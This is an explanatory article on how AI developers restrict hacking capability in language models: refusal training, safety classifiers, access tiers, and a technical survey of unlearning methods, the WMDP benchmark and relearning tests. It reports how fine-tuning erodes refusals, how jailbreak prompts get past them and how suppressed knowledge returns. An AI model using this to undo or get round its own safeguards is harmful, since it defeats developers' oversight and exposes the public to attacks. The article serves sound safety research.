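# Why AI developers filter hacking requests instead of removing the ability to hack

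## What is a dangerous capability, and how can a developer restrict it?

Large language models produce text, including program code, on request. The strongest now write software well enough to find mistakes in it too, including some that let an outsider take over a machine. OpenAI and Anthropic, American companies that sell access to such models, have left this ability in their leading products but restrict its use. They train the models to decline requests for help with attacks, and they run automated detectors that intervene when a model might have answered anyway.

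### How a model gets its abilities

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that determine what it is likely to write next for any given input. Pretraining largely sets these weights. The model predicts each next fragment of an enormous quantity of text and code, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly whenever a prediction is off. A skill such as spotting bugs develops because it improves the predictions, without anyone programming it in, and engineers know of no single block of weights they could delete to remove it.

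Later training turns this raw predictor into a product. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, then have it attempt tasks, score the attempts and adjust its weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. This stage provides some of the model's skill at long programming jobs and teaches it how to respond to users, including which requests to decline.

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller dataset. A developer might fine-tune a model to decline certain requests, and a law firm might fine-tune one on its own contracts. Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining, and anyone who has the model's weights can do it.

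### What a model can do and what it agrees to do

A model's capability is what it can do when it tries, whether or not it normally agrees to. For example, a model that declines to write an exploit may still be able to write one. An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw to make software do something its owner never allowed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, shows how wide the gap can be between what a model is able to do and what it will do for an ordinary user. OpenAI tested Astra on writing proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks under the default safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a form of access that OpenAI reserves for vetted defenders. For an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 5% and 90%. An ordinary user can therefore learn almost nothing about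 Astra's skill from a refusal, which reflects OpenAI's policy.

Refusals also make capability harder to measure. On a 60-question biology test in the same document, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as expert level. Many of the misses were refusals or deliberately incomplete answers. OpenAI counted all of those as correct to get an intentionally high estimate, and the score rose to 90%.

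Anthropic uses this distinction in two products. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 runs without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic has kept this arrangement through two upgrades. Fable is again open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November.

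### What makes a capability dangerous

Developers reserve their heaviest restrictions for capabilities that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The harm must also be something the same attacker could not have caused at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. OpenAI tracks three areas on this basis: cyber-offence, biological and chemical weapons, and the automation of AI research.

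Cyber-offence involves more than exploits. An intruder also has to gather information about the target, find a way in and move from machine to machine inside the network, and Anthropic built Fable 5's detectors to cover these steps as well. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* focuses on help that would let more people mount large, sophisticated attacks or make each attack more damaging.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the developers' industry body, describes a rough consensus on two danger signs: a model enables people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, or it carries out a whole attack by itself. Several companies ask whether a model gives attackers "significant" or "material" uplift, meaning help beyond what existing tools offer, but the industry has not yet agreed on how much help that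 is.

Most of these skills are dual use, meaning they serve both attackers and defenders. Defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) noted that security teams often use proofs of concept to understand and fix vulnerabilities. Attackers and defenders also regularly use the same tools. *Navigating Dual-Use*, by Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, gives the examples of Wireshark, which records network traffic, and Metasploit, a toolkit for running exploits. Irregular infers that any refusal policy will turn away some legitimate users and let some malicious ones through, which seems unavoidable when both groups make much the same requests.

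### What the "Critical" rating means

OpenAI grades cyber capability at two levels. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help;
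- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

A zero-day is an exploit for a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

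On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. It released Astra publicly two days later.

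Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of building exploits from known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI suspects that some of those flaws were in its training data. The company therefore tested the model on 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and while working on these Astra found and used two previously unknown ones. OpenAI's experts also had the model attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, with instructions not to give it any ideas of their own. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The model compromised the operating system within 12 hours.

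Irregular ran its own tests for the same document. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes in-house successes on two, so the rating rests partly on judgement. The finding that Astra can discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without guidance doesn't depend on that judgement.

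### Five places to act

A developer can restrict a dangerous capability by changing the training data, using unlearning, training the model to refuse, running classifiers, or controlling who gets access. Suppose a model receives two requests. In the first, a volunteer who maintains a small open-source library asks it to check her code for memory errors and repair any it finds. In the second, a stranger names a program that hospitals run and asks for an undiscovered flaw in it and a working exploit.

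The earliest way to restrict a capability is data filtering, in which the developer leaves chosen material, such as write-ups of past exploits, out of the training data. The developer hopes the model will then give the stranger a useless answer. But the stranger's request and the volunteer's both start with finding the error. A filter broad enough to make the model bad at that step for him will probably make it bad for her too, and a narrow filter still leaves him with much of what he wanted.

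Unlearning has to deal with the same overlap after training. The developer trains the model on everything, then changes it to remove chosen knowledge and keep the rest. If that worked perfectly, the volunteer would notice no difference, and the model would lack the knowledge the stranger wanted. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum called such methods "largely experimental" and reported that developers do not widely use them against cyber-offence.

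Refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place. The developer trains the model on examples until it helps the volunteer and refuses the stranger. A softer variant, safe-completion training, teaches the model to give whatever help it safely can, so the stranger might get general advice on securing hospital software. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compared the two methods on a pair of models with the same architecture and pretraining data, and otherwise the same later training. A developer can evidently choose how a model handles such requests after pretraining has fixed much of what it knows. Trained refusals sometimes fail, though. When OpenAI tested its models with prompts designed to get past their refusals on cyber-offence, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of them and Astra refused 91.5%.

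That leaves a gap for safety classifiers to fill. These are detectors, separate from the model's own refusals, that examine the request, the answer or the model's internal activity. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, responds instead. OpenAI's system for Astra blocks the answer. The volunteer's requests will usually get through. If one doesn't, it is a false positive, a harmless request that a classifier blocks. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's classifiers to be strict and accepted some false positives. At launch, it said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, counting both correct and mistaken triggers on any subject.

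Access control depends on who is asking. If the volunteer wants a proof of concept for her own bug, she can verify her identity and apply to OpenAI's programme for defenders. The stranger is more likely to face tighter restrictions, because OpenAI makes Astra refuse most of the dual-use requests it ordinarily accepts when an account looks risky. Vetting can also fail. The Frontier Model Forum points out that people can fabricate credentials, and that a legitimate organisation may employ someone who means harm.

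### What is left when the weights are public

Classifiers and access control depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. Some developers publish the model's weights, which lets anyone download, run and modify it. A developer can publish a classifier along with such an open-weight model, but whoever runs the model decides whether to switch the classifier on.

The effects of data filtering and unlearning are in the model's weights, so they remain when someone downloads the model. Filtering and unlearning are therefore the two methods that could restrain a user who has no contact with the developer. However, that user can train the model further, which may teach it what it lost or never learned.

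Refusal training also changes the weights, so a freshly downloaded model will decline the stranger's request much as a hosted one does. It is the weakest of the three. According to the Frontier Model Forum, safety training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability intact, and further training can undo the safety training. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), further training on harmful data removed most of the tendency to refuse in five models, and a defence applied during training restored part of it.

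Fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), training on one collection of everyday instructions weakened refusal in all 21 fine-tuned versions of seven chat models, and compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 percentage points. Training on narrower tasks mostly changed refusals by only a few points. Changing how refusals are taught does not seem to be an easy fix. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three training methods on three small open-weight models. No method produced refusals that at once were spread widely through the model, left its general ability intact and remained easy to correct.

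### "Cannot" and "would rather not"

Developers can make a model bad at hacking by making it bad at programming, but no published method has cleanly removed a capable model's ability to hack while keeping its ability to program. The claim that developers cannot remove the ability to hack is therefore about known methods and their side effects. Nobody has proved that removing only that ability is impossible, and someone could find a better method.

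Some developers also want their models to keep the ability to hack. OpenAI argues that models like Astra should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers find them, and Anthropic supplies Mythos to organisations that secure critical software. A company that removed the ability could not serve these customers unless it trained and maintained a second model. Irregular also observes that overly strict policies drive away valuable customers, which gives developers a financial motive. These companies might well choose filters even if removal worked, so their preference for filters is poor evidence that removal fails. Better evidence comes from researchers who have tried to remove knowledge from a trained model and then checked whether it was gone.

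## How does unlearning try to delete knowledge from a trained model?

To make a trained model unlearn something, its developer prepares two collections of text. The forget set holds the data whose effect on the model should disappear, such as write-ups of exploits. The retain set holds data on which the model should perform as well as before.

### The ideal is a model that never saw the data

The cleanest way to remove the influence of a forget set would be to train a new model on everything else. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, treat this retrained model as the target that cheaper methods should imitate. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question has forgotten the forget set, but it misses the target because it is useless for anything else. A model that produces gibberish on the forbidden topic also misses the target, because a model that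 had never read about the topic would still write fluent sentences about it but get the content wrong.

Retraining is too expensive to do routinely, because the developer would have to repeat pretraining and all later training each time somebody found more material to remove. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) note in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* that guarantees based on exact retraining are usually infeasible for large language models. Researchers therefore fine-tune the existing model for a fairly small number of steps and hope the result is close to what retraining would have produced.

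Researchers can check how closely an unlearned model matches a retrained one only in artificial cases. TOFU, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used, has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. These people don't appear in pretraining data, so a model knows about them only after fine-tuning on the questions and answers. Researchers then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. To get a retrained model for comparison, they repeat only the short fine-tuning without those authors, which takes little compute. A statistical test then shows whether the two models' answers differ detectably.

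When researchers try to make a model unlearn hacking, they have no ideal model to compare it with. Nobody can list all the documents from which a model learned to find bugs, and nobody is going to pretrain a large model a second time without them for comparison. Researchers instead use a sample of hazardous text as the forget set and hope the model also forgets everything similar.

### Gradient difference

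Most unlearning methods share one template, which Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, a review of twelve methods:

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ gets smaller as the model forgets, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ gets larger as the model loses what it should keep. The number $\lambda \geq 0$ sets how much the retain loss counts. The methods differ mainly in their forget loss.

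Gradient difference makes the simplest choice, which is to run ordinary training backwards. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to a text $y$ after an input $x$. Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and so makes the training text more probable. Gradient difference raises this loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set:

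$$L_{\text{GD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over a dataset. Minimising the formula lowers the probability of hazardous text while keeping the probability of harmless text high.

The logarithm in the forget term has no lower bound, so the term keeps falling as the model gives a hazardous passage less probability. A passage contributes −0.69 when its probability is one half and −13.8 when its probability is one in a million. Training therefore continues to push just as hard on passages that the model has already stopped producing, which changes weights that the model also uses for other text.

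The model's general performance quickly drops to zero and its output turns to gibberish, a result Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. When they tried to make a model forget 1% of the TOFU authors, raising the loss on the forget set gave the best results at the sixth training step, after which the results worsened sharply. Adding a retain term did not prevent this. A developer could stop training at the best step, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern for predicting which step that would be.

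### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, gives the forget loss a floor. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from a common way of fine-tuning models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They dropped the preferred answers and treated every item in the forget set as a rejected one. The forget loss becomes

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

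where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the original model gave to the same text, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how soon the pressure to forget fades. As the model's probability for a hazardous text approaches zero, the fraction vanishes and the loss settles at $\log 1 = 0$. There is nothing further to gain.

The same change also weakens the push on each text as the model forgets it. Each NPO step equals a step of plain loss-raising multiplied by a weight:

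$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal, so $W$ is 1 and the methods behave identically. With $\beta = 1$, $W$ falls to 0.18 once the model's probability for a text has dropped to a tenth of its original value, and to 0.02 at a hundredth. From then on, that text has little effect on training. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, plain loss-raising moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, NPO becomes plain loss-raising.

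In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on TOFU, NPO with a retain term was the only method that properly forgot 10% of the authors while keeping most of the model's general performance. The model gave fluent but wrong answers about the deleted authors, much as a model never trained on them would. Oddly, giving the retain term more weight also improved forgetting, up to a point. The researchers suspect that the retain term preserves the form of an answer, so the forget term changes only the facts.

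Later work confirms the difference in stability, but not on every task. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) reports that gradient difference reduced general performance on TOFU to zero when the task was to forget 5% of the authors, while NPO with the same retain term scored 0.55. On the 10% task, however, gradient difference scored 0.56, about the same as NPO. The damage evidently doesn't grow in step with the size of the forget set, which makes it hard to predict.

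Invented biographies are also easy to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge. NPO is more stable than gradient difference, but it still damaged Llama-3 8B Instruct, an open-weight model, when Fan and colleagues used it to try to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. The model wrote nonsense when asked about the forbidden material, and it became much worse at following instructions and solving arithmetic word problems.

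### Representation misdirection

Unlike gradient difference and NPO, which work on the model's output, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activations. These are long lists of numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next, with one list for every fragment of text. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) designed RMU to corrupt the activations when the text is hazardous and leave them alone otherwise.

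They pick one layer in the model. Let $M_\theta(t)$ be the activations at that layer for a text fragment $t$ in the model under modification, and $M_0(t)$ the activations for the same fragment in an untouched copy. The two losses are

$$L_f = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \big\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \big\rVert^2\right]$$

$$L_r = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \big\lVert M_\theta(t) - M_0(t) \big\rVert^2\right]$$

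Here $|x|$ is the number of fragments in a passage $x$, and the double bars with the exponent give a squared distance. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is a random vector of length one, which the researchers draw once and keep fixed, and $c$ sets how far along $\mathbf{u}$ the activations should go. Training minimises $L_f + \alpha L_r$, where $\alpha$ corresponds to $\lambda$ in the general template.

On a passage about hacking, the forget loss pushes the activations towards an arbitrary point unrelated to the passage. Later layers then receive oversized, meaningless input that they can make little use of. On a harmless passage, the retain loss keeps the activations where they were. Li and colleagues found they needed to change the weights of only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it, so the method takes little compute.

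For the cyber forget set, they searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and kept the passages most relevant to the hazardous topics. Their retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also assembled a retain set about ordinary computer security, but RMU worked better when the forget and retain sets had little in common, because closely related retain text retaught the model some of the forgotten material. However, training on general Wikipedia articles doesn't preserve what a model knows about defending computers, which the volunteer with the open-source library depends on.

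### How WMDP measures forgetting

The same paper introduced the usual test of whether such methods work on hazardous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions are a proxy because publishing dangerous ones would help attackers. They cover knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or forms part of hazardous knowledge, and exclude anything that experts flagged as sensitive.

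The cyber part, WMDP-Cyber, has 1,987 questions covering the stages of an attack: gathering information about a target, finding a flaw and preparing an exploit, launching it, and keeping control afterwards. Li and colleagues emphasize the second stage most because they regard it as often the hardest. In questions on that stage, the model has to interpret program code or recorded network traffic.

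Every WMDP question has four options, so a model that guesses at random gets 25%. Successful unlearning should bring the score down to about that level. A broken model would also score 25%, so researchers also test general knowledge, normally with MMLU, a collection of four-option questions on 57 academic subjects. Unlearning should leave the MMLU score unchanged.

Li and colleagues compared RMU with three older methods on Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, and then applied RMU to two larger ones.

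| Model | Method | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | none | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | LLMU | 39.5% | 44.7% |
| Zephyr-7B | SCRUB | 39.3% | 51.2% |
| Zephyr-7B | SSD | 35.0% | 40.7% |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | none | 49.7% | 72.6% |
| Yi-34B | RMU | 29.0% | 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | none | 52.0% | 68.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | RMU | 30.8% | 67.1% |

The older methods removed a good deal of general knowledge but only a modest amount of hazardous knowledge. RMU lowered scores on WMDP-Cyber close to chance and reduced MMLU scores by only one or two points, which looks like the clean removal developers want.

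But the MMLU average hides the damage because it covers 57 subjects. If every subject counted equally, one could fall from 60% to chance and lower the average by only about 0.6 points. When Li and colleagues looked at individual subjects, they found that RMU had preserved knowledge of college computer science but had removed introductory knowledge of computer security along with the hazardous kind. They concluded that the method "unlearns too much".

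They also thought that unlearning in cybersecurity might hurt defenders as much as attackers. They suggested giving ordinary users the unlearned model and approved professionals the original. Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos is similar, but it uses classifiers instead of unlearning.

### A worked example

Raw percentages are awkward to compare, since a quarter of the answers come free. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest. Its accuracy $a$ will be about $k + (1-k)/4$, which rearranges to

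$$k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}$$

Zephyr-7B scored 44.0% on WMDP-Cyber before unlearning, which means it knew roughly 25% of the answers after adjusting for guessing. After RMU it scored 28.2%, which corresponds to about 4%. Its adjusted score on MMLU fell only from 44% to 43%. By this measure, RMU removed about five-sixths of the hazardous knowledge and hardly any of the general knowledge.

Atil and colleagues combine the two results into a single score. They multiply the share of hazardous answers that the model does not know by the share of general answers that it does:

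$$S = (1 - k_{\text{hazard}}) \times k_{\text{general}}$$

When only the cyber questions are counted, Zephyr-7B scores 0.75 × 0.44 = 0.33 before unlearning. RMU raises the score to 0.96 × 0.43 = 0.41, close to the 0.44 that perfect removal without side effects would get. LLMU lowers it from 0.33 to 0.81 × 0.26 = 0.21, because the loss of general knowledge outweighs the forgetting. A model that guesses on every question scores zero, but an untouched model already scores well above zero, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the same model's score before unlearning.

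RMU looks less impressive on newer models, and its effect varies from one to another. Atil and colleagues applied it to four open-weight models with seven to eight billion weights, using the biology and cyber forget sets together. The score rose from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral-7B, did not change on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and rose from 0.27 to 0.28 on Olmo 3. Their own variant of RMU did better on three of the models but scored 0.00 on Llama 3.1, which means the model's general knowledge had fallen to chance.

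Researchers still propose unlearning methods and test them in much the same way. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports lower WMDP scores than RMU and slightly higher MMLU scores on two small models, including the same Zephyr-7B. It also uses Wikitext as its retain set.

### More refusals, almost the same knowledge

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, October 2026) addressed the overlap between harmful and harmless requests. Ronchetti observed that defenders' and attackers' questions use the same vocabulary and produce similar activations, so preserving a model's performance on general text such as Wikipedia protects the wrong knowledge. His method, OBU, protects the model's ability to answer harmless questions that closely resemble the hazardous ones.

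It works by restricting which changes to the weights are possible. Ronchetti ran harmless security questions and other harmless dual-use questions through the model and recorded the activations entering certain layers. He then found the main directions in which these activations vary and collected them as the columns of a matrix $V$. The matrix

$$P = I - VV^{\top}$$

removes from any list of activations the part that lies along those directions ($I$ is the matrix that changes nothing, and $V^{\top}$ is $V$ with rows and columns swapped). Every change to the weights, $\Delta W$, must pass through this matrix and becomes $\Delta W P$. If the activations $h$ from a harmless question lie entirely within the protected directions, then $Ph = 0$, and the change has no effect on them. In practice Ronchetti protected the directions that account for 95% of the variation, so a little can still leak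 through. In the layers he modified, these took up only 8% of the available dimensions on average, which left plenty of room for unlearning.

Within those limits, the main version of OBU raises the prediction loss on 800 passages of hazardous cyber text, with a floor to prevent collapse. Ronchetti tested it on four open-weight models with three to four billion weights. He gave them 519 pairs of hazardous and harmless questions and recorded whether they complied or refused. He also ran the WMDP-Cyber and MMLU benchmarks.

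The most striking result came from Qwen3.5-4B, which complied with 93 of the 519 hazardous requests (17.92%) before unlearning and eight (1.54%) afterwards. It still answered every harmless question. Yet its accuracy on the 1,987 questions in WMDP-Cyber fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%. With the correction for guessing, those scores are about 32% and 31%.

If OBU had erased the knowledge behind the hazardous answers, the WMDP score should have dropped as well. The compliance figure can't show whether the knowledge was erased, because it measures only whether the model tried to answer, not whether the answer was any good. A model that had lost the knowledge might still comply and give a wrong answer.

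The same procedure produced no additional refusals in SmolLM3-3B, which complied with 98.8% of hazardous requests before unlearning. OBU includes no examples of refusals, so it could not teach SmolLM3 to refuse. Qwen3.5-4B, however, already refused most hazardous requests because of its earlier training. Ronchetti's explanation is that the procedure makes technical continuations less likely, and a model that has learned to refuse then does so instead. This fits the results well, but four small models are limited evidence. A control run without the protective matrix also cut Qwen's compliance to 4.24%, so most of the effect came from raising the loss alone.

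Qwen may have lost some ability to write out hazardous answers from memory while still recognising them in a list. Ronchetti did not grade the answers themselves, so his data can't exclude this. But a model that recognises nearly as many correct answers as before has not lost the underlying facts. Even when unlearning lowers a score, later fine-tuning can unintentionally restore the knowledge, as Li, Tao and colleagues point out in *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026).

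OBU substantially reduced hazardous knowledge in one model, Granite-4.2-3B, but it also removed much of the model's general knowledge. WMDP-Cyber fell from 38.4% to 28.1% and MMLU from 52.4% to 32.3%. After correcting for guessing, these drops amount to about 77% of the model's hazardous knowledge and 73% of its general knowledge. Protecting more directions restored some of the MMLU score, but also some of the hazardous knowledge. In every configuration where WMDP-Cyber dropped a lot, MMLU dropped as well. Ronchetti did not run RMU or NPO for comparison, so we can't tell from his study whether they would have done better on the same models.

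### What a multiple-choice test misses

In the standard WMDP procedure, the model doesn't write an answer. Researchers take its answer to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability. Fan and colleagues describe a question on which Llama-3 picked the same wrong letter after unlearning by either NPO or RMU, which the test counts as successful unlearning. When asked to write an answer, the model produced nonsense. The test therefore recorded forgetting when the model had lost the ability to write coherently about the subject, and it didn't measure how far the damage extended. On free-form tasks, RMU preserved much more of the model's ability than NPO did, even though the two had similar multiple-choice scores for general ability.

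Hacking also involves much more than knowing facts. Someone looking for a flaw has to read unfamiliar code, guess where the flaw might be, build an input to test the guess, run the program and revise the guess when nothing happens. GPT-6 Astra spent 29 hours on its first working attack on a browser. A WMDP-Cyber question covers at most one step of such work and lists the right answer alongside three wrong ones. Li and colleagues, who built WMDP, partly agree. They caution that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a sequence of steps.

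They do take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge for misuse, an inference that seems safer for biology than for hacking. They checked it for biology with a private set of 122 especially hazardous questions, on which models scored much as they did on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. They describe no equivalent check for cybersecurity. A model that has forgotten what a particular attack tool is for can still read the manual, and if it understands programs well enough to repair them, it can probably work out a good deal about how to break them.

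The models in these studies would have been poor at hacking even before unlearning. Of the three models on which Li and colleagues tried unlearning, Mixtral-8x7B had the highest initial WMDP-Cyber score, 52%, which means that it knew a little over a third of the answers, allowing for lucky guesses. Removing facts from such a model is weak evidence about whether unlearning can remove a skill from one that can find unknown flaws by itself. Li and colleagues, Fan and colleagues and Ronchetti all measured something easier than a direct test would, which would give a capable model real exploit-building tasks and ordinary programming tasks both before and after unlearning.

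## Is unlearned knowledge gone, or only suppressed?

A model that fails a hacking quiz after unlearning may have lost the answers, or it may still hold them in its weights but no longer give them. Its replies look the same in both cases, but the difference appears after a little more training. The model can quickly recover suppressed knowledge, but it would have to relearn deleted knowledge from scratch.

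### Relearning as a test

To tell whether unlearned knowledge was deleted or only suppressed, researchers train the model further and see whether the knowledge returns, which is called relearning. Training on a subject can raise any model's score, so they need to compare the result with that of a second model that never had the knowledge and gets the same extra training.

The figures in this table are invented. Suppose the original model scored 60% on a test with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%.

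| Extra training (invented example) | Unlearned model | Model that never had the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| none | 27% | 26% |
| a little | 48% | 29% |
| more | 56% | 36% |
| a great deal | 59% | 55% |

After a little extra training, the unlearned model has gained 21 points and the other model 3. New learning can explain about 3 of those 21 points, so the other 18 must come from knowledge that was still in the weights. If unlearning had deleted that knowledge, the two models' scores would rise together. The scores nearly meet in the last row because by then both models have had enough training to learn the subject properly, so the speed of recovery is more informative than the final score.

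In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) point out that we can't tell whether a given amount of retraining is small or large without a reliable baseline. Some unlearning methods also slow further training, which can make it look as if the knowledge was deleted.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, built their own small models, with 100 million weights each, which let them compare a model that had unlearned something with one that had never learned it. They trained one model on equal amounts of English and Korean text and another on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages until the two barely differed, which is about as good a result as a developer could hope for from unlearning. But when the researchers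 then trained both models on Korean, the copy learned it much faster than the English-only model.

The researchers also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The two copies behaved alike and differed only in their starting weights, so the first copy must have kept some of its Korean even though it did not show in its outputs. The same thing happened with arithmetic, when the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

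Other comparisons with retrained models support the same conclusion. On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models quickly recovered the forgotten answers after gradient-based unlearning or NPO. Models unlearned with the paper's own method resisted recovery for longer, but not as long as retrained models. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compared activations instead of relearning speed, and found that a model's outputs can show forgetting while its activations still don't resemble a retrained model's.

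### Why hiding is easier than deleting

A small change to a model's weights can have a large effect on its answers. Suppose the last layer gives the right answer a score of 5.0 and the best wrong answer 4.6. Lowering the right answer's score by half a point makes the model choose the wrong one. The earlier computation that favoured the right answer is still in place, and adding the half point back restores the right answer.

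Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found that the accuracy of two open-weight models, Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B, could fall sharply after unlearning while their internal features stayed largely intact. Small changes near the output were enough to cause the drop. In some runs the model's general performance also collapsed but came back after brief further training, so even a model that looks broken may have lost very little.

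Unlearning tends to suppress knowledge rather than remove it because the forget loss falls when the model's output changes or, in RMU's case, when the activations at one layer change. Also erasing the knowledge from the weights doesn't lower that loss further, and it tends to raise the retain loss because other text depends on many of the same weights.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, describe this in geometric terms. A model's activations vary in many directions, but a few directions account for most of the variation, because a great many texts share them. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning mainly changed the activations along these shared directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change. The researchers derived an approximate rule for how much of the change along direction $k$ relearning undoes:

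$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction, $T$ is the amount of further training and $c$ is a positive constant. If $c\,\sigma_k^2\,T$ equals 3 for a shared direction, relearning undoes 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same training undoes 3%. The rule assumes the model responds linearly to training, so it is better for explaining the pattern than for predicting exact numbers.

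*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) examined what the directions represent. On a forget set about biology, the strongest directions corresponded to broad terms such as "virus" and everyday words such as "the", while the weakest responded to specialised details. The 50 strongest also accounted for 36% of the variation on harmless text. Ordinary unlearning therefore disturbs parts of the model that are used for all sorts of text, while most of the specific facts are stored elsewhere. Almost any related training will repair the damage.

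### How much comes back

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that, for models of useful size, researchers have no retrained model to compare with, so they use indirect measures instead.

Deeb and Roger found a way to do without the never-trained model. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if

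$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has truly lost this fact, its weights should be no different, apart from chance, from those it would have had if the year had been 1949.

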